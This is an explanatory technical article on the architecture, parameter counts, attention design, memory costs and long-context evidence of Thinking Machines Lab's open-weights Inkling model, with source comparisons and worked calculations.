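# The architecture and multimodal training of Thinking Machines' Inkling model

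## What Thinking Machines released and how to read its specification

Inkling is a large language model that Thinking Machines Lab, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released on 15 July 2026. It takes in text, images and sound and produces text. It has 975 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and uses about 41 billion of them for each piece of input. Anyone may download the parameters, run the model and change it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described it as the company's first foundational model, built from scratch rather than adapted from another company's model.

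Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. By July, investors had put in $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*, though the company had not yet released anything. Its first product was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one's own examples. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* lists researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley among Tinker's early users. They were fine-tuning other developers' models because the company had none of its own. John Schulman, the chief scientist, said on a podcast that the company would offer its own model in 2026.

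### What the company published

Inkling's parameters, or weights, are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in two versions: the original and a compressed one for recent NVIDIA chips. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. The announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), gives a few paragraphs each to architecture and training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) is a brief version of the standard document on a model's properties, test results and limits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) follows the European Union's format for disclosing training data. The company also worked with the makers of several open-source programs that load and run models, including Hugging Face's Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, so working code for Inkling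 is public.

"Open weights" is the accurate name for such a release. Anyone can inspect every weight in the finished model, but Thinking Machines did not release the training data or the pretraining code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model.

The written documents give little detail. In *Inkling* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison found the model card much shorter than those that American labs usually publish, and saw "almost nothing of interest" in the general data statement that accompanies it. The company has since announced two smaller models, in *Introducing Inkling-Small* (30 July 2026) and *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026).

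### Tokens, layers and the two stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Inkling also turns patches of an image and slices of a recording into tokens. Each token enters the model as a vector of 6,144 numbers. The released configuration file, which lists the settings a program needs to load the weights, sets the vocabulary size at 200,058 entries. Red Hat AI hosts a readable copy.

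That vector then passes through 66 layers, one after another. A layer of a transformer, the design that nearly all large language models share, has two parts. Attention lets a token draw information from the tokens before it. A feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a change and adds it. If h is the vector at position t, A the attention step and F the feed-forward step, one layer does this (rescaling and some small filters left out):

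h′ₜ = hₜ + A(h₁, …, hₜ)

h″ₜ = h′ₜ + F(h′ₜ)

Engineers call the running total the residual stream. The 66 layers make 132 additions to it, and the model uses the final vector to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token according to those scores, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

Inkling has two parameter counts because it is a Mixture-of-Experts model. In nearly all its layers, F is a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The total count includes all stored parameters, while the active count includes only those used for a single token.

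Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of data. For text, the usual penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training program adjusts the parameters in tiny steps to lower the average penalty. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

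Post-training shapes how a model behaves. Thinking Machines Lab began Inkling's post-training with a small amount of training on example answers from other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It spent most of the remaining effort on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward scores the attempts. The company trained Inkling "from scratch" in the sense that it did not start from anyone else's weights, although other developers' models wrote some of the text Inkling learned from. In the European form, the company names no other model on which Inkling depends.

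### The headline figures

| Property | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 975 billion | Company statement, open to checking against the configuration |
| Active parameters per token | 41 billion | Company statement, open to checking against the configuration |
| Layers | 66 | Configuration file |
| Context window | Up to 1,048,576 tokens | Configuration file |
| Pretraining data | 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video | Company statement |
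| Inputs | Text, images, audio | Company statement and serving code |
| Output | Text | Company statement and serving code |

All 975 billion parameters must be available in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so the total determines how much memory an operator must buy. The 41 billion parameters used for each token roughly determine how much arithmetic it requires. Estimating the cost of running Inkling from the total alone therefore gives too high a figure, but hardware sized for only 41 billion parameters cannot hold the model.

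The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account at once. The company gives it as "1M", rounded from exactly 2²⁰. This is a software limit and doesn't measure how well the model works with a text that long. At launch, Tinker offered Inkling with smaller windows of 64,000 and 256,000 tokens.

The 45 trillion token figure is the hardest in the table to check, because the model's weights don't record how many tokens it was trained on. On the European form, the company ticked the highest available box for text, "more than 10 trillion" tokens, which is consistent with the 45 trillion figure but doesn't confirm it.

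### Video is training data, not a listed input

Several descriptions of Inkling wrongly list video as an input. Techzine's *Thinking Machines Lab releases Inkling, an open-weights model* reported that the model "processes text, images, audio, and video". The same article also misreported 45 trillion tokens as 45 quadrillion. NVIDIA's *Inkling*, a documentation page for engineers who want to fine-tune the model, also lists video as an input.

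The model card lists text, images and audio as inputs, and lists video only under training data. vLLM's guide to running the model, *thinkingmachines/Inkling*, also gives "text/image/audio in, text out". vLLM's code for the model stops with the error "Only image or audio modality is supported" if a request contains anything other than text, images or audio.

A reader could mistakenly conclude that Inkling accepts video as input, because the announcement lists all four media in a single sentence about pretraining. The copy of the model card that Thinking Machines Lab posted with the weights is also inconsistent. Its description of the architecture has "images and video" passing through the image component, but the list of inputs a few lines below leaves video out. The phrase has some basis, since the image component has a built-in time dimension. But Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking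 Machines* (2026), an introduction by engineers who helped prepare the public code, treats video as a possibility for later fine-tuning and notes that they had not evaluated it. Until someone does, video input is something the architecture provides for but not a documented ability of the model.

### What the company built it for

Thinking Machines wrote in its announcement that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and its own results support this. On the text-only version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Inkling scored 29.7%, the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 40.1% and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3%, according to the model card.

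Thinking Machines trained Inkling on coding, reasoning, tool use, images, audio and other tasks, with the stated aim of giving customers with very different needs a broad base to customise. This makes commercial sense because the company sells customisation. Axios described the strategy as a bet that businesses care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can customise.

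To illustrate the idea, Thinking Machines asked Inkling to fine-tune itself into a version that never uses the letter "e", which prompting alone could not reliably produce. Inkling drafted a plan, generated a test and training examples, ran the training job through Tinker and loaded the new weights. This demonstrates the workflow clearly, but it is weak evidence that Inkling adapts well, because the company chose the task, a computer can check the result by searching for one letter, and no other model attempted the same task for comparison.

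Thinking Machines' admission about Inkling's strength is easy to believe, because a developer has little reason to understate its own model. The company's claim that Inkling makes a good base for fine-tuning deserves less trust, because it is a sales claim and the benchmark scores in the model card measure only the model as released. Testing whether Inkling improves more than its rivals after a customer's fine-tuning would require fine-tuning several models on the same data.

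### Which sources can settle what

For the model's structure, the configuration file and the code take precedence over other descriptions because a computer uses them to run the model. If the file gave the wrong width or number of layers, the weights would fail to load or the output would be gibberish, and users would have noticed within hours. A loose description isn't tested this way. For example, NVIDIA's *Inkling* (2026), an entry in the chip maker's model catalogue, calls the model a "Mamba-hybrid" handling text and images in its summary. Mamba is a design that replaces attention with a compact running memory. The summary is wrong about both the design and the inputs, since the configuration has attention in all 66 layers, no Mamba component, and a section of audio settings.

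The choice of source matters even among technical pages. Hugging Face's *Inkling* (2026), the reference page for the Transformers code, lists a maximum of 131,072 positions, an eighth of the model's real context window. That number is the code's default, and the configuration file released with the weights replaces it with 1,048,576.

The company's statements are the only evidence about the data, the hardware and the length of training, because neither the file nor the code covers them. These statements are specific and mostly consistent, but the two copies of the model card differ on a few scores. On GDPVal-AA v2, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, Inkling has 1,238 points on the company's site and 1,233 on Hugging Face. Gaps of that size change nothing important, but they are a reason not to rely on the last digit.

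Outside analysis ranks below both for facts about how Thinking Machines made the model, but it is still useful for interpretation. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, examined the configuration and found a limit on how far back the model's learned signal for word order reaches, a detail "easy to miss when reading only the release post". Outsiders can also run tests that the company did not. Some are less independent than they look, because Hugging Face and the developers behind vLLM both worked with Thinking Machines on the launch.

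Thinking Machines released Inkling without a technical report, the long paper in which a lab describes a model's design, its data and the experiments behind its choices. Such a report would normally fill many of the gaps, but none appears to have followed by early December 2026. The Transformers reference page still had a blank template where a paper's title, authors and abstract should be. In October, *Cascadia* (2026), a study of running the model across eleven personal computers, cited the announcement and the model card as its references for Inkling.

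The absence matters most to readers who want to know why Inkling was designed as it was. Raschka points out that the release contains no ablation for the small filters in every layer of the model. In an ablation, developers remove one component, train the model again and compare the results. The company also writes that its method of encoding word order performs better than the common one and works better on long texts, but it published no experiment showing by how much or at what model size. The configuration proves only that Inkling uses the method.

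## How the 975 billion parameters are arranged

Almost 99% of Inkling's parameters are in its experts. Of the 66 layers, 64 have 258 experts each, or 16,512 in all. A token goes through only eight experts in each of these layers. Two of the eight are shared experts, which process every token. A small component called the router picks the other six from the remaining 256, the routed experts. The first two layers each have one large "dense" block instead of experts, and every token uses all of it.

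Thinking Machines Lab wrote in its announcement that this part of the model "largely follows DeepSeek-V3", an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Inkling differs from DeepSeek-V3 in how it weighs the shared experts against the routed ones.

### From one token to eight experts

In each of the 64 expert layers, the program takes the token's vector x, which has 6,144 numbers, and works through these steps:

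1. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix with one row per expert. This gives a raw score s for each of the 258 experts.
2. A sigmoid function squeezes every raw score into the range between 0 and 1, using σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 2.2 becomes 0.9.
3. The program adds a stored number, the load-balancing bias, to the score of each routed expert and picks the six with the highest sums. The shared experts take no part in this contest, because they always run.
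4. From the eight scores, now without the bias, the program computes a weight w for each of the eight experts.
5. Each of the eight experts processes x, and the program adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

If E₁ to E₈ are the eight experts and w₁ to w₈ their weights, the feed-forward step from x is therefore

F(x) = w₁E₁(x) + w₂E₂(x) + … + w₈E₈(x)

An expert is a small network made of three matrices. Two of them each turn the 6,144 numbers into 3,072. The program passes one of these results through a smooth on-off function called SiLU and multiplies it, number by number, with the other. The third matrix turns the product back into 6,144 numbers:

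E(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) × (W_up x) ]

The sigmoid scores each expert separately. A softmax would instead make the scores add up to one, so raising one expert's score would lower the others. With a sigmoid, several experts can score highly for the same token, or none can, and this matters for the shared experts.

The word "expert" misleadingly suggests a specialist in a subject such as law or chemistry. The router picks six of 256 experts afresh for every token in every layer, so it makes 64 choices per token, each from about 369 billion possible combinations. In vLLM's code, image patches and slices of sound go through the same layers and experts as text. The announcement does not describe what individual experts respond to.

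### Keeping the experts evenly loaded

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to do well early in training receives more tokens, learns more from them and then receives still more, while others receive too few to learn anything useful. Uneven loads also waste hardware, because operators spread the experts over many chips and a layer is finished only when its busiest chip is. With perfectly even loads, each of Inkling's routed experts would process 6 of every 256 tokens, or 2.3%.

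The older remedy is an extra term in the training penalty, known as an auxiliary loss. The model then learns to minimise

prediction penalty + α × (a measure of how uneven the loads are)

where the developer sets the number α. This creates a conflict. The router receives one signal to send a token where it is best processed, and another to send it where there is room. A large α balances the loads at the expense of prediction, and a small one leaves them uneven.

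The load-balancing bias replaces that term, so the prediction penalty contains no balancing term. In the usual form of the method, the training program counts how many tokens each expert has received, then slightly raises the bias of underused experts and lowers the bias of overloaded ones. Suppose two experts compete for the last of the six places, with scores of 0.52 and 0.50. If the second has a bias of +0.03 and the first has none, the second gets the token. The weight of its output still depends on the original score of 0.50, so the bias affects which expert is chosen but not how much its output counts.

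Thinking Machines Lab states only that Inkling's router uses an "auxiliary-loss-free load-balancing bias". It does not give the size of the adjustments or show how evenly the load was spread across experts. The biases come with the released weights and normally stay fixed during inference. They reflect the mix of training data, so an operator whose requests are all of one kind may see a less even load.

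### The shared-expert sink

Shared experts are meant to handle the processing that nearly every token needs, so that the routed experts can specialize. Most models with shared experts add those experts' output to the total for every token, regardless of the router's scores.

In Inkling, the router scores the two shared experts as well. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model*, written by the developers of one of the programs that run Inkling, gives the clearest account. After picking six routed experts, the program puts their scores together with the two shared scores and normalises all eight as one group:

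wᵢ = σ(sᵢ) / [σ(s₁) + σ(s₂) + … + σ(s₈)]

The formula in the LMSYS account takes the logarithms of the sigmoid scores, a common way to keep very small numbers accurate, and normalises them with a softmax. This gives the same weights as normalising the scores directly. The eight weights add up to one, so a shared expert can gain weight only if the others lose some.

The table shows the calculation for one token, using made-up scores. The six routed scores add to 4.0 and the two shared scores to 1.0, so Inkling divides each score by 5.0. The last column shows a conventional design, in which the model normalises only the routed scores and adds the shared experts with a weight of 1.

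| Expert | Score σ(s) | Weight in Inkling | Weight × 8 | Weight with shared experts outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed A | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.44 | 0.225 |
| Routed B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.28 | 0.200 |
| Routed C | 0.70 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.175 |
| Routed D | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.150 |
| Routed E | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| Routed F | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| Shared 1 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 1 (fixed) |
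| Shared 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 1 (fixed) |

A second token might suit none of the routed experts, so that its six best scores are each a quarter of those in the table and add up to 1.0, while the shared scores are unchanged. In the conventional design, the weights would stay the same, because dividing the six scores by their sum keeps only their relative sizes. In Inkling, the total is now 2.0, so the shared experts' part of the weight rises from one fifth to one half. The name "sink" fits because the shared experts take up the weight that the routed experts lose.

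The column "Weight × 8" shows the weights multiplied by the "route scale" of 8 set in Red Hat AI's copy of the configuration. That configuration also turns on a learned "global scale", and vLLM's code passes both to the function that computes the weights. Since eight experts run, multiplying by 8 makes the average weight exactly one, as it would be if the model simply added the experts' outputs. The table leaves out the global scale, which would not change the weights' proportions because it multiplies all eight by the same factor.

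The released model depends on this arrangement. vLLM's code for the expert layers stops with an error unless the configuration has a sigmoid router, normalisation after the choice of experts and the shared-expert sink. In its launch post, vLLM (2026) presented the sink as something existing models lack, and LMSYS called the design novel. Both groups were launch partners, and neither post compares this part of Inkling with other models in any detail.

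The company published no comparison with ordinary shared experts, so it is unknown whether the sink makes the model better. There is reason to expect only a modest gain, because a conventional shared expert also receives the token's vector and can learn to produce a large output for some tokens and a small one for others. The sink makes that adjustment easier to learn, since the router can make it by changing a single score, but it doesn't give the model a new ability. Scoring the two shared experts adds only two rows to the router's matrix, about 12,000 parameters in a layer that has 14.6 billion.

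### Counting the parameters

The configuration gives the dimensions of nearly every large matrix in the model, so anyone can check the company's two headline figures by multiplication. An expert has three matrices, each 6,144 by 3,072:

3 × 6,144 × 3,072 = 56.6 million parameters

Across 64 layers with 258 experts each, the experts total 935 billion parameters. The dense blocks in the first two layers have the same three-matrix form as the experts but an inner width of 24,576, which gives each block 453 million parameters.

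Attention uses far fewer parameters. Its matrices have about 132 million in each of 55 layers and about 120 million in each of the other 11, which compute fewer keys and values per token. The remaining large items are two embedding tables. The input embedding turns a token's number into a vector, and the output embedding turns the final vector into a score for every token. Some models use one table for both, but vLLM's code shows that Inkling has two, since it loads them from separate entries in the weight files. Each has 201,024 rows, slightly more than the 200,058 tokens in use.

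| Part | Calculation | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 64 layers | 258 stored and 8 used per layer, 56.6 million each | 935.0 | 29.0 |
| Dense blocks, 2 layers | 3 × 6,144 × 24,576 each | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attention, 66 layers | 55 × 132 million + 11 × 120 million | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Input and output embeddings | 2 × 201,024 × 6,144 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Routers, 64 layers | 258 × 6,144 each | 0.1 | 0.1 |
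| Sum, before rounding the parts | | 947.0 | 41.1 |

The count of active parameters agrees with the company's figure of 41 billion when it includes the whole input embedding table, although a text token reads only one row of it. Counting only that row gives 39.8 billion, so the company seems to have counted both the input and output embedding tables in full. Attention has less than 1% of the stored parameters but about a fifth of the active ones, because every token uses all the attention parameters.

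The total does not agree. It is 28 billion below the stated 975 billion, a gap of almost 3%.

### The missing 28 billion

The parts that the table omits are too small to account for the gap. The short filters in every layer add about 4 million parameters, and the lookup table that turns sound levels into vectors adds about 8 million.

The released weight files provide a check that doesn't depend on the configuration. Hugging Face displays a parameter count of 952 billion for an independent mirror of Thinking Machines Lab's 16-bit files. The reseller haimaker.ai lists the model at 952.4 billion but doesn't give a source. Both figures are much closer to 947 billion than to 975 billion.

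Most of the remaining 5.4 billion parameters appear to belong to eight draft layers, which are not included in the count of 66. These small extra layers guess several tokens ahead to speed up generation. The configuration doesn't give their full dimensions, but a cut-down copy of the model helps to estimate them. *Inkling mini bf16*, a user's page on Hugging Face, offers a version with 12 layers, 16 routed experts per layer and two draft layers, made only for testing software. This version keeps the original image and audio components, and its other weights are also copied from the full model. Its files take up 30.79 GiB, or about 16.5 billion parameters at two bytes each.

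The method in the table gives 15.1 billion for that copy, which leaves 1.4 billion for two draft layers and the image and audio components. In the full model, 5.4 billion is left for eight draft layers and the same components. The six extra draft layers therefore account for the difference of 4.0 billion, or about 0.66 billion each, and all eight come to roughly 5.3 billion. Including the draft layers brings the calculation to within about 0.1 billion of the total in the files, but it is still about 23 billion below the company's figure.

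One source does list 975 billion parameters for the model's 4-bit version: Thinking Machines Lab's *thinkingmachines/Inkling-NVFP4*, a page in Dell's section of Hugging Face. Compressing a model to 4 bits makes each weight less precise but doesn't add weights, so the page probably repeats the company's figure. It is weak evidence against the count from the 16-bit files.

The first two of Inkling's 66 layers are dense. The configuration sets the boundary at layer 2, counting from zero, Raschka read it the same way, and the page for the cut-down copy also lists layers 0 and 1 as dense in the original. If all 66 layers had 258 experts each, the experts would come to 964.2 billion parameters, and attention, embeddings and routers would bring the total to 975.3 billion, which matches the 975 billion figure. Replacing the two dense blocks with full sets of experts would add 28.3 billion parameters,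 which is the size of the gap.

The active count is 41 billion whether or not the first two layers are dense, so it can't be used to determine which total is right. A dense block is 24,576 numbers wide, exactly eight times the width of an expert, so it has as many parameters as the eight experts that a token uses in any other layer.

Inkling-Small has a similar discrepancy. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* gives a total of 276 billion parameters. According to *Inkling Small mlx 4bit*, a user's Hugging Face page for a compressed version, the original 16-bit files take up 531.9 GB, or about 266 billion parameters. Inkling-Small's first two layers are also dense, according to the component breakdown in FriendliAI's *What is quantized to what*. Each expert has 25.2 million parameters. With experts in 40 of the 42 layers, they total 259.7 billion. With experts in all 42, they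 would total 272.7 billion, leaving about 3 billion of the stated 276 billion for attention and embeddings, which is plausible for a model of that width.

Treating every layer as an expert layer therefore reproduces the published total for Inkling and comes close for Inkling-Small. This doesn't establish how Thinking Machines Lab calculated its totals, and neither the announcement nor the model card breaks down the 975 billion. The difference between 975 billion and 952 billion has little practical effect, since the files total roughly 1,900 GB and are only about 45 GB smaller than the headline figure implies. For calculating storage, 952 billion is the better figure.

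### What sparsity buys and what it costs

Inkling is a sparse model, meaning it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Raschka calculated this fraction as about 4.2% by dividing the 41 billion parameters used per token by the total of 975 billion. Using the total of 947 billion from the configuration gives 4.3%.

Using only some of the parameters for each token reduces the arithmetic. Each weight that a token uses requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so Inkling needs roughly 82 billion operations per token, plus the work of comparing the token with earlier ones. If every token used all 947 billion parameters, it would need about 1.9 trillion, 23 times as many. The saving applies in both training and use. Developers accept the complexity of a router because a sparse model can hold far more parameters than a dense model that needs the same arithmetic,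 and they expect the extra parameters to improve its predictions. The company has not released a dense model trained on the same data, so outsiders cannot measure how much Inkling gains.

The main drawback is memory use, since every expert has to stay loaded. The 16-bit version requires about 2 TB of GPU memory, according to Hugging Face.

Part of the saving also disappears when a server handles many requests together, as commercial servers do. The chips read only eight experts' weights in each layer for a single token, but different tokens need different experts. If the choices were even and independent, 30 tokens would use about half of the routed experts in a layer, and 100 tokens would use about 91%. The arithmetic per token stays low, but the chips read nearly all the weights. Large batches make up for this by spreading each read over more tokens, so a sparse model suits a busy service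 better than a single user.

Because of sparsity, each routed expert also processed only part of the training data, about 1.05 trillion of the 45 trillion pretraining tokens if loads were even. The shared experts and the attention matrices processed all 45 trillion.

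## Attention layers and the million-token context

The experts process each token separately, so information moves between tokens mainly through attention. In a long text, attention can take more arithmetic than the rest of the model, because the arithmetic for each token grows with the number of earlier tokens. Inkling limits this growth by restricting most of its attention layers to the last 512 tokens.

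### Queries, keys and values

Every layer has 64 attention heads that work in parallel. They use three kinds of vector, each 128 numbers long, made by multiplying a token's vector by learned matrices. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at the current position. The key represents the kind of information a token holds, and the value is the information itself.

Each head compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. For the token at position i and an earlier token at position j, the score is

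sᵢⱼ = α (qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here qᵢ · kⱼ is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and α is a scaling factor. Inkling also brings queries and keys to a standard size beforehand and adds a term for the distance between the two tokens. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

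oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

If the text had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the head's output would be 67% the first token's value, 24% the second's and 9% the third's. Another matrix combines the outputs of all 64 heads into the change that the layer adds to the residual stream.

### Why a long context is expensive

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay the same however much text follows. The program stores them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them for each new token. This saves a lot of computation, but the cache grows with the length of the text.

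The remaining arithmetic is large. For each earlier token, an attention head uses 256 operations to compute the score and 256 to add the weighted value. With 64 heads, each layer uses 32,768 operations per earlier token. If all 66 layers covered a context of 1,048,576 tokens, each new token would require about 2.3 trillion attention operations, 28 times the 82 billion that Inkling's weights require. The number of attention operations needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length.

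Memory is a separate problem. All the users of a server share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, except for any opening text it shares with others. Large batches therefore do little to reduce the amount of cache data the server reads per conversation.

### Five local layers, then one global layer

In a local layer, a token can attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, while in a global layer it can attend to the whole context. Inkling repeats a block of five local layers followed by one global layer 11 times, for a total of 55 local and 11 global layers.

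The announcement gives only the 5:1 ratio. The configuration lists every local layer by number, and vLLM's guide gives the same totals. The last layer is global, which Hugging Face says helps the model build "feature-rich representations". This layer lets the model attend to the whole text once more just before it scores the next token.

At the full context length, a local layer makes 2,048 times fewer comparisons for a new token than a global one. The software running the model can also delete a local layer's keys and values once they are more than 512 tokens old, so that part of the cache soon stops growing. The saving depends on the software treating the two kinds of layer differently. LMSYS's SGLang, for example, keeps separate caches for global layers, local layers and the short filters.

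### Fewer keys and values than queries

A second saving comes from grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Every layer of Inkling has 64 query heads. Global layers have 8 key-value heads, each shared by 8 query heads, while local layers have 16, each shared by 4.

Thinking Machines Lab mentions only the 8 in its announcement, so readers could easily assume it applies to every layer, but the configuration has separate settings for the two kinds of layer.

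The eight heads in a group can use different queries, but they share the same keys and values, so the layer stores less varied information about each token. The company hasn't explained why it gave the local layers twice as many key-value heads as the global layers, but a likely reason is that the extra heads use little memory there. Going from 8 to 16 in all the local layers adds only about 0.12 GB to a conversation's cache, while the same change in the global layers would add 47 GB at the full context length.

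### The memory calculation

At 16-bit precision each number takes two bytes. A global layer stores one key and one value for each of its 8 key-value heads, so every token takes up

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes

in each global layer. With 16 key-value heads, the figure for a local layer is 8,192 bytes, but only for the latest 512 tokens. The table applies these numbers to one conversation of 1,048,576 tokens and compares Inkling with two designs that save less.

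| Arrangement | Calculation | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling's 11 global layers | 11 × 4,096 bytes × 1,048,576 | 47.2 GB |
| Inkling's 55 local layers | 55 × 8,192 bytes × 512 | 0.23 GB |
| 66 global layers with 8 key-value heads | 66 × 4,096 bytes × 1,048,576 | 283.5 GB |
| 66 global layers with 64 key-value heads | 66 × 32,768 bytes × 1,048,576 | 2,268 GB |

Grouped-query attention cuts the cache of one conversation by a factor of eight, and the local layers cut it by a further factor of six. Without these two savings, the cache would be larger than the model's 16-bit files. The global layers hold almost all of the remaining cache, so doubling the local window would add only 0.23 GB, while making one more layer global would add 4.3 GB.

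The table leaves out the eight draft layers that speed up generation. These layers need their own caches when an operator turns them on. The configuration marks six of them as local. If the other two have the same 8 key-value heads, they would add 8.6 GB at full context length. vLLM's guide describes all eight as full-attention layers, which would add 34 GB, but the configuration is the better evidence.

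Operators can shrink the cache further by storing it at lower precision. LMSYS reports that 8-bit storage roughly doubles the number of tokens that fit, so a 47 GB cache would shrink to about 24 GB. Its program compares queries and keys in 8-bit arithmetic but, to protect accuracy, converts the values back to 16 bits before adding them up.

Memory use and computation both grow with context length. The next table gives Inkling's figures for the two context lengths Tinker offered at launch and for the full window.

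| Tokens in context | KV cache | Operations per new token for attention over earlier tokens | Operations per new token for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 3.2 GB | 25 billion | 82 billion |
| 262,144 | 12.0 GB | 95 billion | 82 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 47.5 GB | 379 billion | 82 billion |

Inkling's design makes a million-token context practical, but using it still takes a lot of computation and memory. Beyond about 225,000 tokens, attending to earlier text takes more arithmetic than all the multiplications by the model's weights. Ten simultaneous conversations at full length would need about 475 GB for their caches alone, and Hugging Face advises operators who run out of cache memory to lower the context limit.

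### How distant information reaches the current token

If all 66 layers were local, information could still travel further than 512 tokens, because each layer could pass it on by up to another 511. It could travel at most about 34,000 tokens in total, and every transfer would have to preserve it. A global layer can pass information across any distance in one step.

Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), a test on long credit agreements, provides a realistic example. One question is how much "Available Liquidity" a company must maintain. To answer it, a model has to find the clause that sets the minimum and also the contract's definition of the term. Suppose the definition is at token 10,000, the clause at token 60,000 and the question at token 150,000. Inkling could connect them like this:

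1. In layers 1 to 5, which are local, every token gathers information from the text just before it. The tokens of the clause come to represent its meaning, and the tokens of the question come to represent what the user wants.
2. In layer 6, which is global, a query from the question matches keys in the clause, 90,000 tokens back. The layer adds the matching values to the question's vectors.
3. In layers 7 to 11, the local layers spread this information among the tokens of the question, and the experts process it.
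4. In layer 12, the next global layer, a new query that now reflects the clause can match the definition, 140,000 tokens back.

Because the definition comes before the clause, a global layer could also have connected the two when the model read the clause. Answering the question would then take only one lookup. Real attention heads probably divide the work less neatly, and Thinking Machines Lab has published no study of where Inkling's heads attend.

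Each token can attend to the full context in 11 layers, compared with 66 in a fully global model of the same depth. Inkling can partly compensate by writing out its reasoning, since each new token goes through all 11 global layers again. The local layers may also help the global layers track word order. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, a 2026 paper on similar hybrid models, reports that sliding-window layers create a preference for recent tokens that carries over into the global layers.

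Being able to reach a token doesn't guarantee that the model will pick it out. Suppose one relevant token has a score of s and n irrelevant ones each have a score of 0. The relevant token then receives a weight of

exp(s) / [exp(s) + n]

To get half of the total attention weight, a token must score 6.2 higher than the others if there are 512 of them with equal scores, but 13.9 higher if there are 1,048,576. Inkling's global layers enlarge the scores in very long texts, which works against this dilution of attention. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) recommends a similar combination for other hybrids, limiting position-aware attention to a window and strengthening global attention as the input grows. Whether this combination works well in Inkling at a million tokens needs to be tested.

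### Evidence on usable length

vLLM's developers have confirmed that a 4-bit version of Inkling runs with the full window on four AMD chips, but this says nothing about the quality of the answers.

Thinking Machines Lab also published little evidence of how well Inkling handles long contexts. The company capped its coding tests at 256,000 tokens per attempt and did not report how many attempts came near the cap. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, carries the note "w/ ctx management", which usually means software removes older material as the context fills up. The results tables in the announcement and the model card include no test of retrieval from a long text, and neither document gives the length of the texts used in training. The model card lists "degraded performance in long multi-turn conversations" among the limitations Inkling may share with other models,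 but does not give the length at which it begins.

CorpFin provides the most useful independent result. It has 858 questions on 43 credit agreements, contracts that often exceed 200 pages. Vals AI asks a model each question in three ways: with only the pages needed for the answer, with about 80 pages, and with as much of the document as fits in the model's context window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers.

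As of 12 August 2026, Inkling ranked seventh of 134 models, with a score of 68.57%. Claude Opus 5 led with 73.19%, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 71.56%. Inkling-Small scored slightly higher than Inkling, at 69.62%. The next five models below Inkling were within about half a point of it, so its exact rank means little, but it is clearly in the leading group on this task.

Inkling's runs on Vals AI's CorpFin test used an average of about 79,600 tokens per question. A third of the runs supplied only a few pages, so the other two thirds probably averaged nearer 120,000 tokens. The results are solid evidence of how Inkling handles contracts of ordinary length, which fill roughly a tenth of the advertised window. Vals AI ran Inkling with a window of 256,000 tokens, so the test could not have used much longer inputs. Vals AI has since retired CorpFin because the scores had stopped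 improving.

Other common tests stop at similar lengths. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which requires reasoning across long documents, uses 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its top score, 88.7% for Kimi K3, therefore does not measure performance at a million tokens.

*You don't need long context* (2026) describes a longer test, with 550 questions at five lengths from 64,000 to 1 million tokens, and uses another, RULER, at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens. No independent result for Inkling at such lengths appears to have come out by early December 2026.

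Long-context results depend on the type of test as well as its length. In the popular "needle in a haystack" test, a model must find one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. Chroma's *Context Rot* cautions that this test typically rewards direct word matching, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that a model can use all of a long text equally well. A more informative test would keep the question and evidence the same, add more and more surrounding text, and measure how quickly the answers get worse.

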